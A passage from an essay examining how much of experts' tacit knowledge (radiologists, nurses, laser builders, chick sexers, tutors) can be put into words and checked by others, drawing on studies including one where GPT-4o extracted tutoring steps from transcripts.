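| Earlier image of a breast that later had cancer, with signs visible in hindsight | 0.65 |
| Healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one | 0.64 |
| Earlier image from a woman who later had cancer, with no visible signs | 0.56 |

The score is the probability that a specialist rates a random image from the set as more abnormal than a random normal one. A score of 0.56 is slightly better than guessing. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a specialist who flagged 10% of the normal images would flag about half of the images with cancer, but only about 14% of the earlier images with no visible signs.

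With 40 images of each kind, someone guessing would score between 0.37 and 0.63 about 19 times out of 20. On the images with no visible signs, only two of the 23 specialists scored higher than that. However, 20 scored above 0.5, and the group's result remained significant when the researchers removed the two images with the highest ratings. Differences in breast density, a known risk factor, did not explain the group's result. But all the specialists rated the same images, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other women's scans than it may seem.

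*Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) again found that radiologists did better than chance and better than untrained viewers, though the signal was weak. Unlimited viewing time made no consistent difference. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images twice, seeing each for half a second. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, only 13 radiologists had a score of 0.6 or above between their first and second ratings, and none reached 0.75. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31.

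Averaging ten radiologists' ratings would raise reliability from 0.31 for a single rating to about 0.82 for the average, by the standard formula for combining raters (10 × 0.31/(1 + 9 × 0.31)). This would suit a tree of people, who could each give a quick rating without explaining it. But averaging would not make the ratings accurate if the underlying signal is weak.

The impression may still be useful. Brennan and colleagues cite screening studies in which radiologists called women back because something seemed wrong, though the radiologists could not say where. These women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely as others to develop large or aggressive cancers within three to ten years.

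### A doctor's gut feeling

Family doctors see many feverish children, very few of whom are seriously ill. In a BMJ study, Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues examined whether a doctor's "gut feeling" that something was wrong added any information when the doctor had judged the child's illness not to be severe.

*A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* that delay hospital admission describes a group of children, six of whom turned out to have a serious infection. Acting on clinicians' gut feeling could have caught two of the six but would also have raised 44 false alarms, so about one alarm in 23 would have been right. That may be worthwhile when the alternative is to send a dangerously ill child home. But with only six cases, the true proportion that gut feeling would catch could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

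The feeling was most likely to arise when the child had had convulsions or the parents were worried. The child's appearance, breathing and drowsiness also mattered. A doctor can ask about all of these and write them down. The parents' worry may itself be partly tacit, since they know how the child normally behaves when ill but may not be able to say what is different this time.

Other studies have been less favourable to gut feeling. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, 518 clinicians in England assessed 8,394 children with coughs and other symptoms of respiratory infection. Again, the feeling had recognisable sources, including parents' reports of severe symptoms, paleness, fast breathing and crackling sounds in the chest. Clinicians prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital when they had the feeling. But once the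 researchers adjusted for the other factors, gut feeling did not predict whether a child would return with a worsening illness.

One explanation is that the feeling summarized signs the clinicians had already recorded, and so added no information. Another is that it did add information, but the treatment it prompted kept some children from getting worse. The study can't show which is right, because nobody could ethically have told the clinicians to ignore their concerns.

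In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling in recognition of serious bacterial infections*, a gut feeling that something was wrong again had little predictive value, especially among junior doctors. But feeling reassured that the child had a minor illness did predict that there was no serious bacterial infection.

### The nurses who could not say how they knew

Premature babies are vulnerable to sepsis, a bloodstream infection. A blood culture can confirm it but takes 24 hours, which may be too late. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could recognise infected babies before the blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that the nurses at first couldn't describe how they did it. By asking about specific cases, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter identified a range of cues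 and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Klein (2004), in *The Power of Intuition*, describes two nurses he calls Darlene and Linda. Darlene had worked in neonatal intensive care for six years. Linda was an experienced nurse but new to the unit, and was looking after a premature girl called Melissa. Near the end of a night shift, Darlene walked past and thought that the baby "just looked funny". She looked more closely and saw that a small heel prick from a blood test was still bleeding, the skin was blotchy, and the belly was slightly swollen. The chart showed that Melissa's temperature had fallen throughout the shift. When Darlene asked, Linda said the baby had been lethargic. Darlene phoned the doctor, who ordered antibiotics immediately. A culture confirmed sepsis a day later.

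Linda had noticed almost all of these signs, but each had an innocent explanation. The baby's temperature had stayed in the normal range, so she had only turned up the heat, four times. The technician might have pricked the heel clumsily, and babies sleep a lot.

A tree of people could easily make Linda's mistake. If four participants each see one temperature reading and answer whether it is normal, all four will say yes. A fifth who sees all the readings would notice the fall, but only if someone thinks to ask about the trend. The same problem arose with the letter strings in which every pair of letters was allowed but the order was wrong, though here one well-chosen question solves it.

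### How the interviews work

The researchers used the critical decision method, which Klein and others had developed by interviewing fire commanders. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe it in detail. The interviewer does not ask experts for their rules. Instead:

1. The expert chooses a real incident, usually a recent one, in which experience mattered and a less experienced person might have failed.
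2. The expert tells the story from start to finish, with few interruptions.
3. Together they draw up a timeline of the main events, including what the expert saw and did.
4. The interviewer goes back to each point where the expert's view of the situation changed, and asks what they noticed, what they expected to happen next, and what earlier cases it reminded them of.
5. At each point where someone could have acted differently, the interviewer asks what the alternatives were, why the expert rejected them, what further information would have helped, and what would have happened without the action.

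Most of these questions call for memories rather than explanations. A nurse who can't say how she recognises sepsis can still remember that a baby's heel was bleeding. One weakness of the method is that the expert already knows the outcome and may better remember the signs that fit it. Kahneman and Klein regard the interviews as a basis for inferring how experts judge, since people can't reliably explain their own decisions.

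Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, partly addressed the problem of hindsight. She studied necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that kills 20% to 40% of the babies who develop it. In interviews of up to two hours, nurses described a case where they had correctly suspected the disease, then one where they had suspected it wrongly and one where they had missed it. Militello divided the stories into 117 changes in how a nurse saw the situation, and recorded the signs and the level of concern at each. Two people independently classified a sample of these changes and mostly agreed about the signs.

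Nursing textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without separating early from late ones. The interviews produced something closer to a procedure:

- One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool, are a reason to watch for more.
- Two or more early signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, are a reason to tell a doctor or senior nurse.
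- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly, calls for a doctor immediately.

Someone with little experience could follow most of this. But Militello's signs of infection also include the "look of the baby", which is roughly what Darlene noticed first and is still hard to put into words. Militello was surprised to find few differences between 14 nurses who averaged ten years in intensive care and five who averaged two. Two years may be enough to learn the skill, or the interviews may have missed what the best nurses do differently.

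### How the three cases compare

The three judgements differ on the five properties that people may mean when they call knowledge tacit:

| | Unaware of the grounds? | Unable to say them? | Unable to break it down? | Unable to justify it? | Unable to pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's glimpse | Mostly | Mostly, so far | Mostly, so far | Mostly | No |
| Doctor's gut feeling | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
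| Nurse's alarm | Partly, at first | Mostly at first, then partly | Partly | No, after a closer look | No |

The radiologists' first impression from a glimpse is the hardest of these judgments to explain, but *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression about the abnormality of a screening mammogram* reports that software predicted it from measurements of the whole image. This suggests that the impression has a describable basis in the image, although a person could not yet use the measurements to check a scan.

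*Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans or machines* distinguishes two kinds of gist. One guides the eyes to a lesion, which the radiologist can then point to. The other comes from the image as a whole, perhaps from changes in the texture of the breast, so the radiologist has nothing specific to point to. An overseer could ask the radiologist for reasons in the first case, but in the second could only compare the radiologist's ratings with what later happened to the patients.

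Even so, people can learn the second kind without any explanation. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) trained 15 people with no medical background over nine sessions. They were told only each image's category, yet 12 of them improved on every type of image, including those with no visible lesion. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, 20 novices received brief training and then did better than chance on tissue samples shown for half a second. Their impressions seemed to combine several signals, some of which depended on how quickly they had learned what normal tissue looks like. Amplification could therefore copy the skill from examples, but this would not help anyone check it.

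Nurses can pass on some of their knowledge in words. Kahneman and Klein report that Crandall and a colleague confirmed the signs of sepsis with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a widely used training programme. But Darlene told her interviewers that nurses can hardly learn to recognise these signs without seeing them. Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training*, used 14 such interviews to design simulations that reproduce the signs, so that trainees can see them as well as read about them.

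### When the first impression is wrong

*Collaborative clinical reasoning* reports an estimated diagnostic error rate of 10% to 15%, based on American autopsies, though patients who undergo autopsy may not be typical. A common explanation for these errors is fast thinking. For example, doctors may settle on a disease because it comes easily to mind, which psychologists call availability bias.

*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias in Diagnostic Reasoning* describes a review of 100 diagnostic errors that attributed only about 3% to lack of knowledge and most of the rest to faulty reasoning. In one case, a doctor diagnosed sepsis in a patient whose high white blood cell count was stable and came from a bone marrow disorder. This may not have been a failure of reasoning, since a doctor who knew more about the disorder might have interpreted the count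 correctly. Critics argue that biases are hard to identify in hindsight and that such reviews underestimate gaps in knowledge.

The critics seem to have the better case. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, biases contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as gaps in knowledge do, and training doctors to avoid biases has had inconsistent results. So an overseer can't make a doctor's judgement reliable just by asking the doctor to slow down.

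An overseer also can't rely on the doctor to say where the reasoning went wrong. Clinicians are not fully aware of the steps they take or the errors they make, which is why researchers tracked their eye movements in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*. Confidence is not a reliable sign of being right either, so Kahneman and Klein recommend checking whether the situation is predictable and whether the person has had a chance to learn its patterns.

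Darlene's first impression led her to check Melissa. Before phoning the doctor, she examined the baby, read the chart and asked Linda a question, so she had signs that the doctor could assess without having seen the baby.

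## What is lost when a craft or laboratory skill is written down?

Laboratory skills are a clearer test than nursing of how much a written account leaves out, because other people try to work from the account and can usually tell whether they succeeded. For example, someone who builds a laser from a written description can see whether it produces a beam.

### The laser nobody built from the papers

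In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser. Most gas lasers of the time ran at low pressure, because at higher pressure the electric current tends to collapse into a spark. The laboratory avoided this by sending pulses of current across the gas, each too short for a spark to form. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

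In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building a TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Several people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff or students with one. Two people told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

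Collins's interviews suggest that much of the gap arose because scientists didn't share what they could have explained, rather than because nobody could put the skill into words. Some scientists kept things back. One of the Canadians said that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor had to know what to ask. This is relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but don't.

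Often the builders didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer (how strongly it resists changes in current), which people then thought unimportant. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives a similar example. Someone working from a circuit diagram naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who has visited another laboratory builds a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. One sentence about the wire's length would have been enough, if the writers had realised readers needed it.

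Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory gave others the equations for a curved electrode and led them to think it had to be very precise. A British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. But the ones another laboratory had filed roughly to shape from templates worked, and so did the lengths of aluminium banister rail an American laboratory had used.

A later article was much more detailed, with scale drawings, photographs and the manufacturers' part numbers. When an American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, the researchers first telephoned the authors to check the stated tolerances, because they didn't yet trust them. Collins wrote before they had finished, so his study doesn't show whether a thorough article would have been enough. Most of the earlier articles weren't a fair test of written instructions, since their authors mainly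 wanted credit for being first.

Some failures remained unexplained. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up. Collins accepts that the field was unusual because it was so new. Few scientists had learned its tricks as students, so more of those tricks had to pass between laboratories.

### How to hang a crystal

Collins later studied a case in which scientists were trying to help each other. For about 20 years Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extremely long time when set vibrating. Other physicists wanted to use sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but couldn't reproduce the result.

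The quality factor, Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the size of its vibrations falls to about 37% of the starting value after a time

t = Q/(πf)

The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the highest Moscow value, a Q of 4 × 10⁸, corresponds to a t of about 53 minutes. Before 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured a Q above about 5 × 10⁷, which corresponds to a t of just under seven minutes. A crystal loses energy through the thread that holds it, so mistakes usually make Q look too low, and it is hard to overestimate Q by accident.

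*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and that a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then hung one of Checkhov's crystals in 20 different ways over three weeks, but measured a Q no higher than 2 × 10⁷. Checkhov later found in his notebooks that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned with another in 1999, and after a week the group measured a Q of more than 10⁸. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford without him.

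Watching Checkhov taught the group several things:

| What they learned | Why they hadn't learned it by reading | Could a better account have included it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hang the crystal on a very short thread, which is less likely to vibrate along with it | A diagram in the Russians' book showed one, but readers could take it for a rough sketch | Yes |
| Save the best vacuum for the final run, which halves the pumping time before the others | Scientists seldom describe trial runs | Yes |
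| Use fine Chinese silk instead of piano wire | They didn't realise how much the thread mattered | Yes |
| Put the right amount of grease on the thread | The book mentioned pork fat, but nobody had words for the amount | Partly |
| Keep making tiny adjustments for days before believing a low reading | Scientists seldom report how hard a result was to get | Mostly |

The grease was the hardest to describe. Too much makes the thread wobble, and too little makes it stick and slip. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow physicists found that this worked only for people with the right kind of skin. Their notebooks recorded whose grease they had used. One of the physicists judged the amount by the band it left on the crystal, and said he had a feel for what was enough. Weighing the grease or photographing the band might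 have helped a reader, but Collins doesn't mention anyone trying.

In the working paper *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), Collins wrote that the physicists were turning "inexpressible knowledge" into something they could articulate. The published version changed this to "knowledge that no one knew they could or should express". The new wording fits the evidence better, because an instruction like "use a shorter thread" is easy to put into words. For most entries in the table, the obstacle was that nobody knew the information was worth saying.

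Collins suggests that scientists convey the need for patience by reporting how many months and attempts a result first took and how many attempts it takes now. A reader who knows that success took over 150 attempts won't give up after 20. The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to persist. They believed the Russian results within days of arriving in Moscow, without having seen a high reading. Their leader came to trust Checkhov more by watching him correctly predict which changes would improve or worsen the measurement.

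Personal contact may not have been the only way to reproduce the Russian results. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported doing so independently, using tungsten wire. But a participant in a tree of questions, unlike a visitor, would have to think to ask how long the thread should be.

### What the bread machine copied

According to a popular management theory, companies can turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge and build it into products. Its best-known example comes from *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995) by Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi. A team was developing a home bread-making machine, but its first prototype made poor bread. A master baker couldn't tell them what they needed to know, so one developer became his apprentice. She noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. The team built a mechanism to reproduce this movement, and the machine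 made good bread.

In *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, Gourlay doubts that the twist was the secret. He argues that the taste of bread depends on the ingredients, the rising and the baking, not on kneading. The team also made many other changes during development, any of which might have solved the problem. His doubt is reasonable for taste, but kneading does affect texture, which is part of what people like about bread.

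Gourlay's more important objection is that the engineers changed the task instead of capturing the baker's skill. People didn't learn to fly by copying birds closely, and a machine that makes good bread may need quite different knowledge from a baker's. Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the original claim by making bread with and without the machine and comparing the actions involved. They found that the machine imitates only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions. People supply the rest, such as buying suitable flour and deciding whether the loaf is any good. They call the machine a "social prosthesis", which works because people have rearranged their surroundings to suit it.

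The bread machine doesn't contain the baker's knowledge, but the apprentice did learn about the twist, which the baker had failed to mention. Like the short thread, it was easy to describe once someone had noticed it. The machine's manual leaves out nearly everything else the baker knew, and a longer manual would be of little use to owners who only want a loaf. A tree of people who found their own way to do an expert's task would likewise need someone who could recognise a good result.

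### The chick sexers

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males as soon as they hatch, because feeding males wastes money. Obvious differences such as the rooster's comb appear only about a month later. In the 1920s the Japanese discovered how to tell the sexes apart by gently opening a newly hatched chick's vent and looking at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour this way and look at each bead for about half a second.

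Philosophers became interested in chicken sexing because sexers often say they don't know how they do it. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes one who recalled, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". This seems to be knowledge without reasons, which Robert Brandom and other philosophers have discussed. The sexer knows if reliably getting the right answer is enough for knowledge, but not if knowledge requires being able to give reasons.

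*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) examined how experts tell male chicks from females. Irving Biederman had studied a published set of 18 pictures on and off for almost 20 years without seeing what distinguished the males. He and Margaret Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, the difference was simple. The male bead bulges outwards, while the female bead is flat or curves inwards. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

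Biederman and Shiffrar wrote an instruction sheet for telling male chicks from female ones in pictures, which took about a minute to read. Readers had to find two large side lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or slightly above. The part they found there would look round in a male, like a ball or a watermelon, and flattish or pointed in a female, like an upside-down pine tree.

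Biederman and Shiffrar tested 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chick sexing. All of them judged the 18 pictures, half of which showed males. Half the participants then read the sheet before judging the same pictures in a different order, and the others tried again without it. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience also judged the pictures. Because the pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, Biederman and Shiffrar also calculated the expected scores if each type appeared as often as it does among real chicks.

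| | Correct on the 18 pictures | Adjusted for how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices, after reading the sheet | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The novices who didn't read the sheet scored slightly worse the second time, 54% instead of 59%, so the improvement didn't come from seeing the pictures twice. The novices who did read it also came to find the same pictures difficult as the professionals did. The correlation between their scores and the professionals' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

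Biederman and Shiffrar warn that their novices, who had never handled a chick, would probably not match the professionals' accuracy on live birds. The professionals had learned on live birds, and none had ever seen pictures of this kind. With a live chick they can change the pressure of their fingers so that the bead swells and shrinks, which probably makes its shape clearer. In one picture the camera angle made a female's bead look rounded, and all five professionals got it wrong. They reported that their best accuracy on live birds averaged 99.4%, far better than anyone did with the pictures.

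The last few percentage points of accuracy matter a great deal to a hatchery. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid a cent for each chick sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At 99.4% accuracy, a sexer would earn $9.94 on 1,000 chicks and lose $2.10 for six mistakes, leaving $7.84. Someone who was right 89.8% of the time would earn $8.98 but be charged $35.70 for 102 mistakes, and so would owe the hatchery $26.72.

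The professionals said they took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, and over three years to reach their best. They spent much of the extra time learning rare types by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram of what to look for. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types, with the important features marked, could save much of this time. They didn't test this, and an album would not teach novices how to handle the birds. But it would probably help them more than the one-minute sheet, since some rare beads don't show the simple difference in shape.

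The study shows that chick sexers are a poor example of people who know without reasons. They knew where to look, some could roughly describe the shapes, and they could settle a doubtful case by cutting the bird open. But the study doesn't show that professionals use the rule on the sheet. Both groups might find the same pictures difficult because the pictures are unclear, even if the groups use different methods. The professionals told Biederman and Shiffrar that they looked at the bead but also matched each chick to a type they remembered.

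Horsey thinks that chick sexers rely on particular features even when they seem to see the answer all at once. He compares this to reading, where most people feel that they recognise whole words at a glance. But when experimenters asked whether a word was a flower and then showed "rows", which sounds like "rose", readers often said yes. They must have turned the letters into sounds without noticing. It is plausible that sexers also use features they can't name, but the comparison doesn't show which ones. A hatchery has to check the bird to judge the sexer who saw "nothing there".

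## How much of what experts know can be drawn out of them?

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists tried to turn the knowledge of many kinds of experts into explicit rules that a machine could follow. They called the resulting programs expert systems. An early one, DENDRAL, helped chemists interpret mass spectrometer data, but much of its knowledge was in ordinary program code rather than rules. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built to advise doctors on antibiotics, used only rules.

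One MYCIN rule covers patients with bacteria in the blood. If the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, there is suggestive evidence (0.7 on a scale up to 1) that they belong to the group *Bacteroides*. The program chained several hundred such rules together, and a doctor who doubted its advice could ask to see the rules it had used. Each rule was close to a checkable step, a piece of reasoning that is short and clear enough on its own for a person to judge.

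Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, tested MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists judged prescriptions from MYCIN and nine human prescribers without knowing which were the program's. They rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford faculty members. MYCIN was about as good as the faculty, since it received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the best faculty member received 50. The specialists rejected more than a third of even the best set of prescriptions. According to *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an earlier trial had been hard to interpret because specialists disagreed in this way and because judges who know which advice comes from a computer may be biased.

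So explicit rules can match specialists on a narrow problem. But MYCIN could apply its rules only after a doctor had examined the patient and entered the findings. Similarly, someone like the nurse Darlene, who thought a baby "looked funny", would have had to notice the bleeding heel before a program could apply a rule to it.

Builders of expert systems found it slow to get rules from experts, and they called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. An engineer interviewed an expert, drafted some rules and ran them on cases. The expert pointed out the wrong answers, and the engineer revised the rules and tried again. Experts could often see that an answer was wrong without being able to state the rule that would correct it. Some of the delay came from the labour involved, since even knowledge that experts can easily state takes a long time to collect and organise.

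### How much experts leave out

Psychologists and trainers have since developed better interview methods, called cognitive task analysis. One example is the method Klein and MacGregor describe, which drew out the signs nurses use to spot infection. Advocates of these interviews often say that experts leave out about 70% of what they know when they explain a task.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports similar figures from three experts. Researchers filmed them teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They compared transcripts of the lessons with a full list of steps, which they had compiled partly from interviews with three other surgeons.

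| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average number left out |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts therefore left out about 28 of the 46 steps, or 60%. The figures above 70% apply only to knowledge and decisions, and the one for decisions is based on 11 omissions out of 15 chances. The experts explained how to do an action, not just what to do, only 13% of the time. The researchers worked from transcripts, so an action that a surgeon showed but didn't describe probably counted as left out.

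In the interviews, the three experts described an average of 20 steps before the interviewer prompted them and 31 afterwards, so careful questions recovered 11 of the 26 missing steps. Other surgeons must have supplied most of the remaining 15, because the list includes only steps that somebody was able to state. The study therefore measures how much one expert leaves out, but it can't show how much no expert could state. The result supports asking several experts and combining their answers, which a tree of people could do.

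Teaching the missing steps can help a great deal, as the one-minute sheet on chick sexing helped novices, at least with pictures.

### Watching instead of asking

Researchers can also record an expert's decisions and look for a rule that reproduces them. Psychologists have done this since the 1950s with the lens model, based on Egon Brunswik's work. Suppose an admissions officer rates applicants after seeing their exam marks, school grades and reference scores, which are called cues. Once the students have graduated, a researcher can fit two weighted sums of these cues, one to predict the officer's ratings and the other to predict how well the students did.

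The officer's accuracy, r, is the correlation between the ratings and the students' results. It splits into two parts:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgements.

| Term | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Rₑ | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome | 0.79 |
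| Rₛ | How well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judge's ratings | 0.80 |
| G | How closely the two formulas' predictions agree | 0.81 |
| C | How closely the errors of the two formulas agree | 0.05 |

The first part of the equation is the accuracy that a simple rule using stated cues can account for. It is high if the cues predict the outcome and the judge weighs them correctly and consistently. The second part is the remaining accuracy. If the students whom the officer rates higher than the formula does also do better than their cues predict, then C is positive, and the officer is using something that the formulas leave out.

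With the average figures, the first part is 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 = 0.51 and the second is 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60 = 0.02. The total of 0.53 is close to the average accuracy of 0.55 that Karelaia and Hogarth found, but doesn't match it exactly because multiplying averages is not the same as averaging the products. So a simple rule accounts for nearly all of the average judge's accuracy.

Experts differ from this average, with C averaging 0.17 in tasks with expert judges, compared with 0.03 for novices. Putting the experts' other averages into the equation gives about 0.42 for the rule and 0.06 for the remainder, so the rule misses roughly an eighth of their accuracy. C was also 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when researchers supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth think the judges who found their own cues used information that the researchers had not included.

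But the remainder doesn't measure tacit knowledge. An officer who ignores references unless the exam marks are poor is following a rule that is easy to state but that a weighted sum can't represent. The officer might also have noticed something in an interview that nobody wrote down, and be able to say what it was. The small remainders also don't show that experts can put most of their expertise into words. About four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory ones, often with two or three cues that the researchers had chosen, whereas a nurse's hardest problem is deciding which of the things in front of her are cues.

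### When the formula does better than the expert

A formula fitted to a judge's own decisions may be more accurate than the judge, because people get tired or distracted and weigh the same cues differently at different times, while the formula always weighs them the same way. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. The formulas were generally more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, even on cases Goldberg had not used to fit them.

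The lens model equation shows when this will happen. A formula that copies the judge's weights perfectly has an Rₛ of 1, so the second part disappears and its accuracy is G·Rₑ. It does better than the judge whenever

C < (G·Rₑ / √(1 − Rₑ²)) × √((1 − Rₛ) / (1 + Rₛ))

With the averages in the table, the right-hand side is 0.35, far above the average C of 0.05, and the formula's accuracy would be 0.64, against the judge's 0.55. For experts the right-hand side is about 0.23 and C is 0.17, so what the expert knows beyond the formula nearly makes up for the expert's inconsistency. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that the formula's advantage shrinks as judges become more expert. They point out that only tests on new cases, like Goldberg's, can establish that the formula has an advantage.

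Such a formula may not have captured the expert's knowledge. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports that formulas with random weights also predicted outcomes better than human judges did, as long as each cue counted in the right direction. The judge's particular weights therefore may not matter much. Most of the useful knowledge is about which cues to include and whether more of each is good or bad, and experts can usually state both.

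A formula can beat experts and still predict poorly. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes an admissions committee whose ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with what teachers later thought of the students. A formula explained four times as much of the variation, but that was still only about 14%. The committee was poor at this task, so replacing it with the formula would lose little expertise.

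Karelaia and Hogarth's averages are approximate too. The published version of *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008) covers 249 tasks instead of 259. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews didn't properly correct for flaws such as measurement error, which could have distorted their estimates.

### Steps from transcripts

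A language model can study an expert's decisions and describe them in sentences, which are easier to teach than a formula. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to online mathematics tutoring for children in the first to fifth grades, using excerpts from real chats that each end in a child's mistake. In one, a child says that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, has ten left. The original tutor, a novice, said it was a good try and awarded a point. An expert teacher, asked later for a better reply, suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

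Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors and summarised their reasoning as three decisions, each with a list of up to 11 options: what type of error the child made, which strategy to use, and with what intention. Cho and colleagues instead gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 320 excerpts with the novices' and experts' replies, and asked it to extract how the experts think. It produced eight steps, including identifying the mistake, acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

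Cho and colleagues then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics. Each read one kind of guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained, with 85 to 99 in each group. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared each reply with the expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Guidance the novices read | Expert's average lead in points |
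|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Nine steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any transcripts | 0.48 |
| Three steps GPT-4o wrote from transcripts | 0.46 |
| Eight steps GPT-4o wrote from transcripts, with no limit on their number | −0.09 |

Novices with the eight steps did as well as the experts on this scale, and 0.52 points better than novices with the steps from the interviews. None of the other guidance written by GPT-4o did better than the interview steps. The transcripts helped only when the model could choose how many steps to write. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. Its results were unstable with steps based on one to three excerpts and consistently good with steps based on more. A weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, produced steps that didn't improve its replies.

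Cho and colleagues take their results as support for Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell, but the results are weak evidence for it. About four-fifths of the advantage over the interviews came from caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. In the eight steps, tutors begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement, whereas the interview framework only lists encouragement among many options. Any experienced tutor could put that advice into words. The experts may not have thought it worth saying, as with the short thread in the sapphire experiments, or the researchers who condensed the interviews may have given it too little prominence. The comparison also used only one framework, which came from four tutors and was designed more to classify decisions than to coach beginners.

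The scoring is also a limitation because GPT-4o both wrote the steps and rated the replies, although another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, gave similar ratings. To check the ratings, eight experienced tutors scored 40 of the replies. The rank correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for caring but 0.54 for usefulness, so the ratings were least dependable on the quality that matters most for learning. When GPT-4o wrote replies without guidance, it scored only 0.04 points below the expert teachers. Either it was already nearly as good as they were, or the scale missed much of what makes them good. No child read the new replies, so the study couldn't test which would have taught the most.

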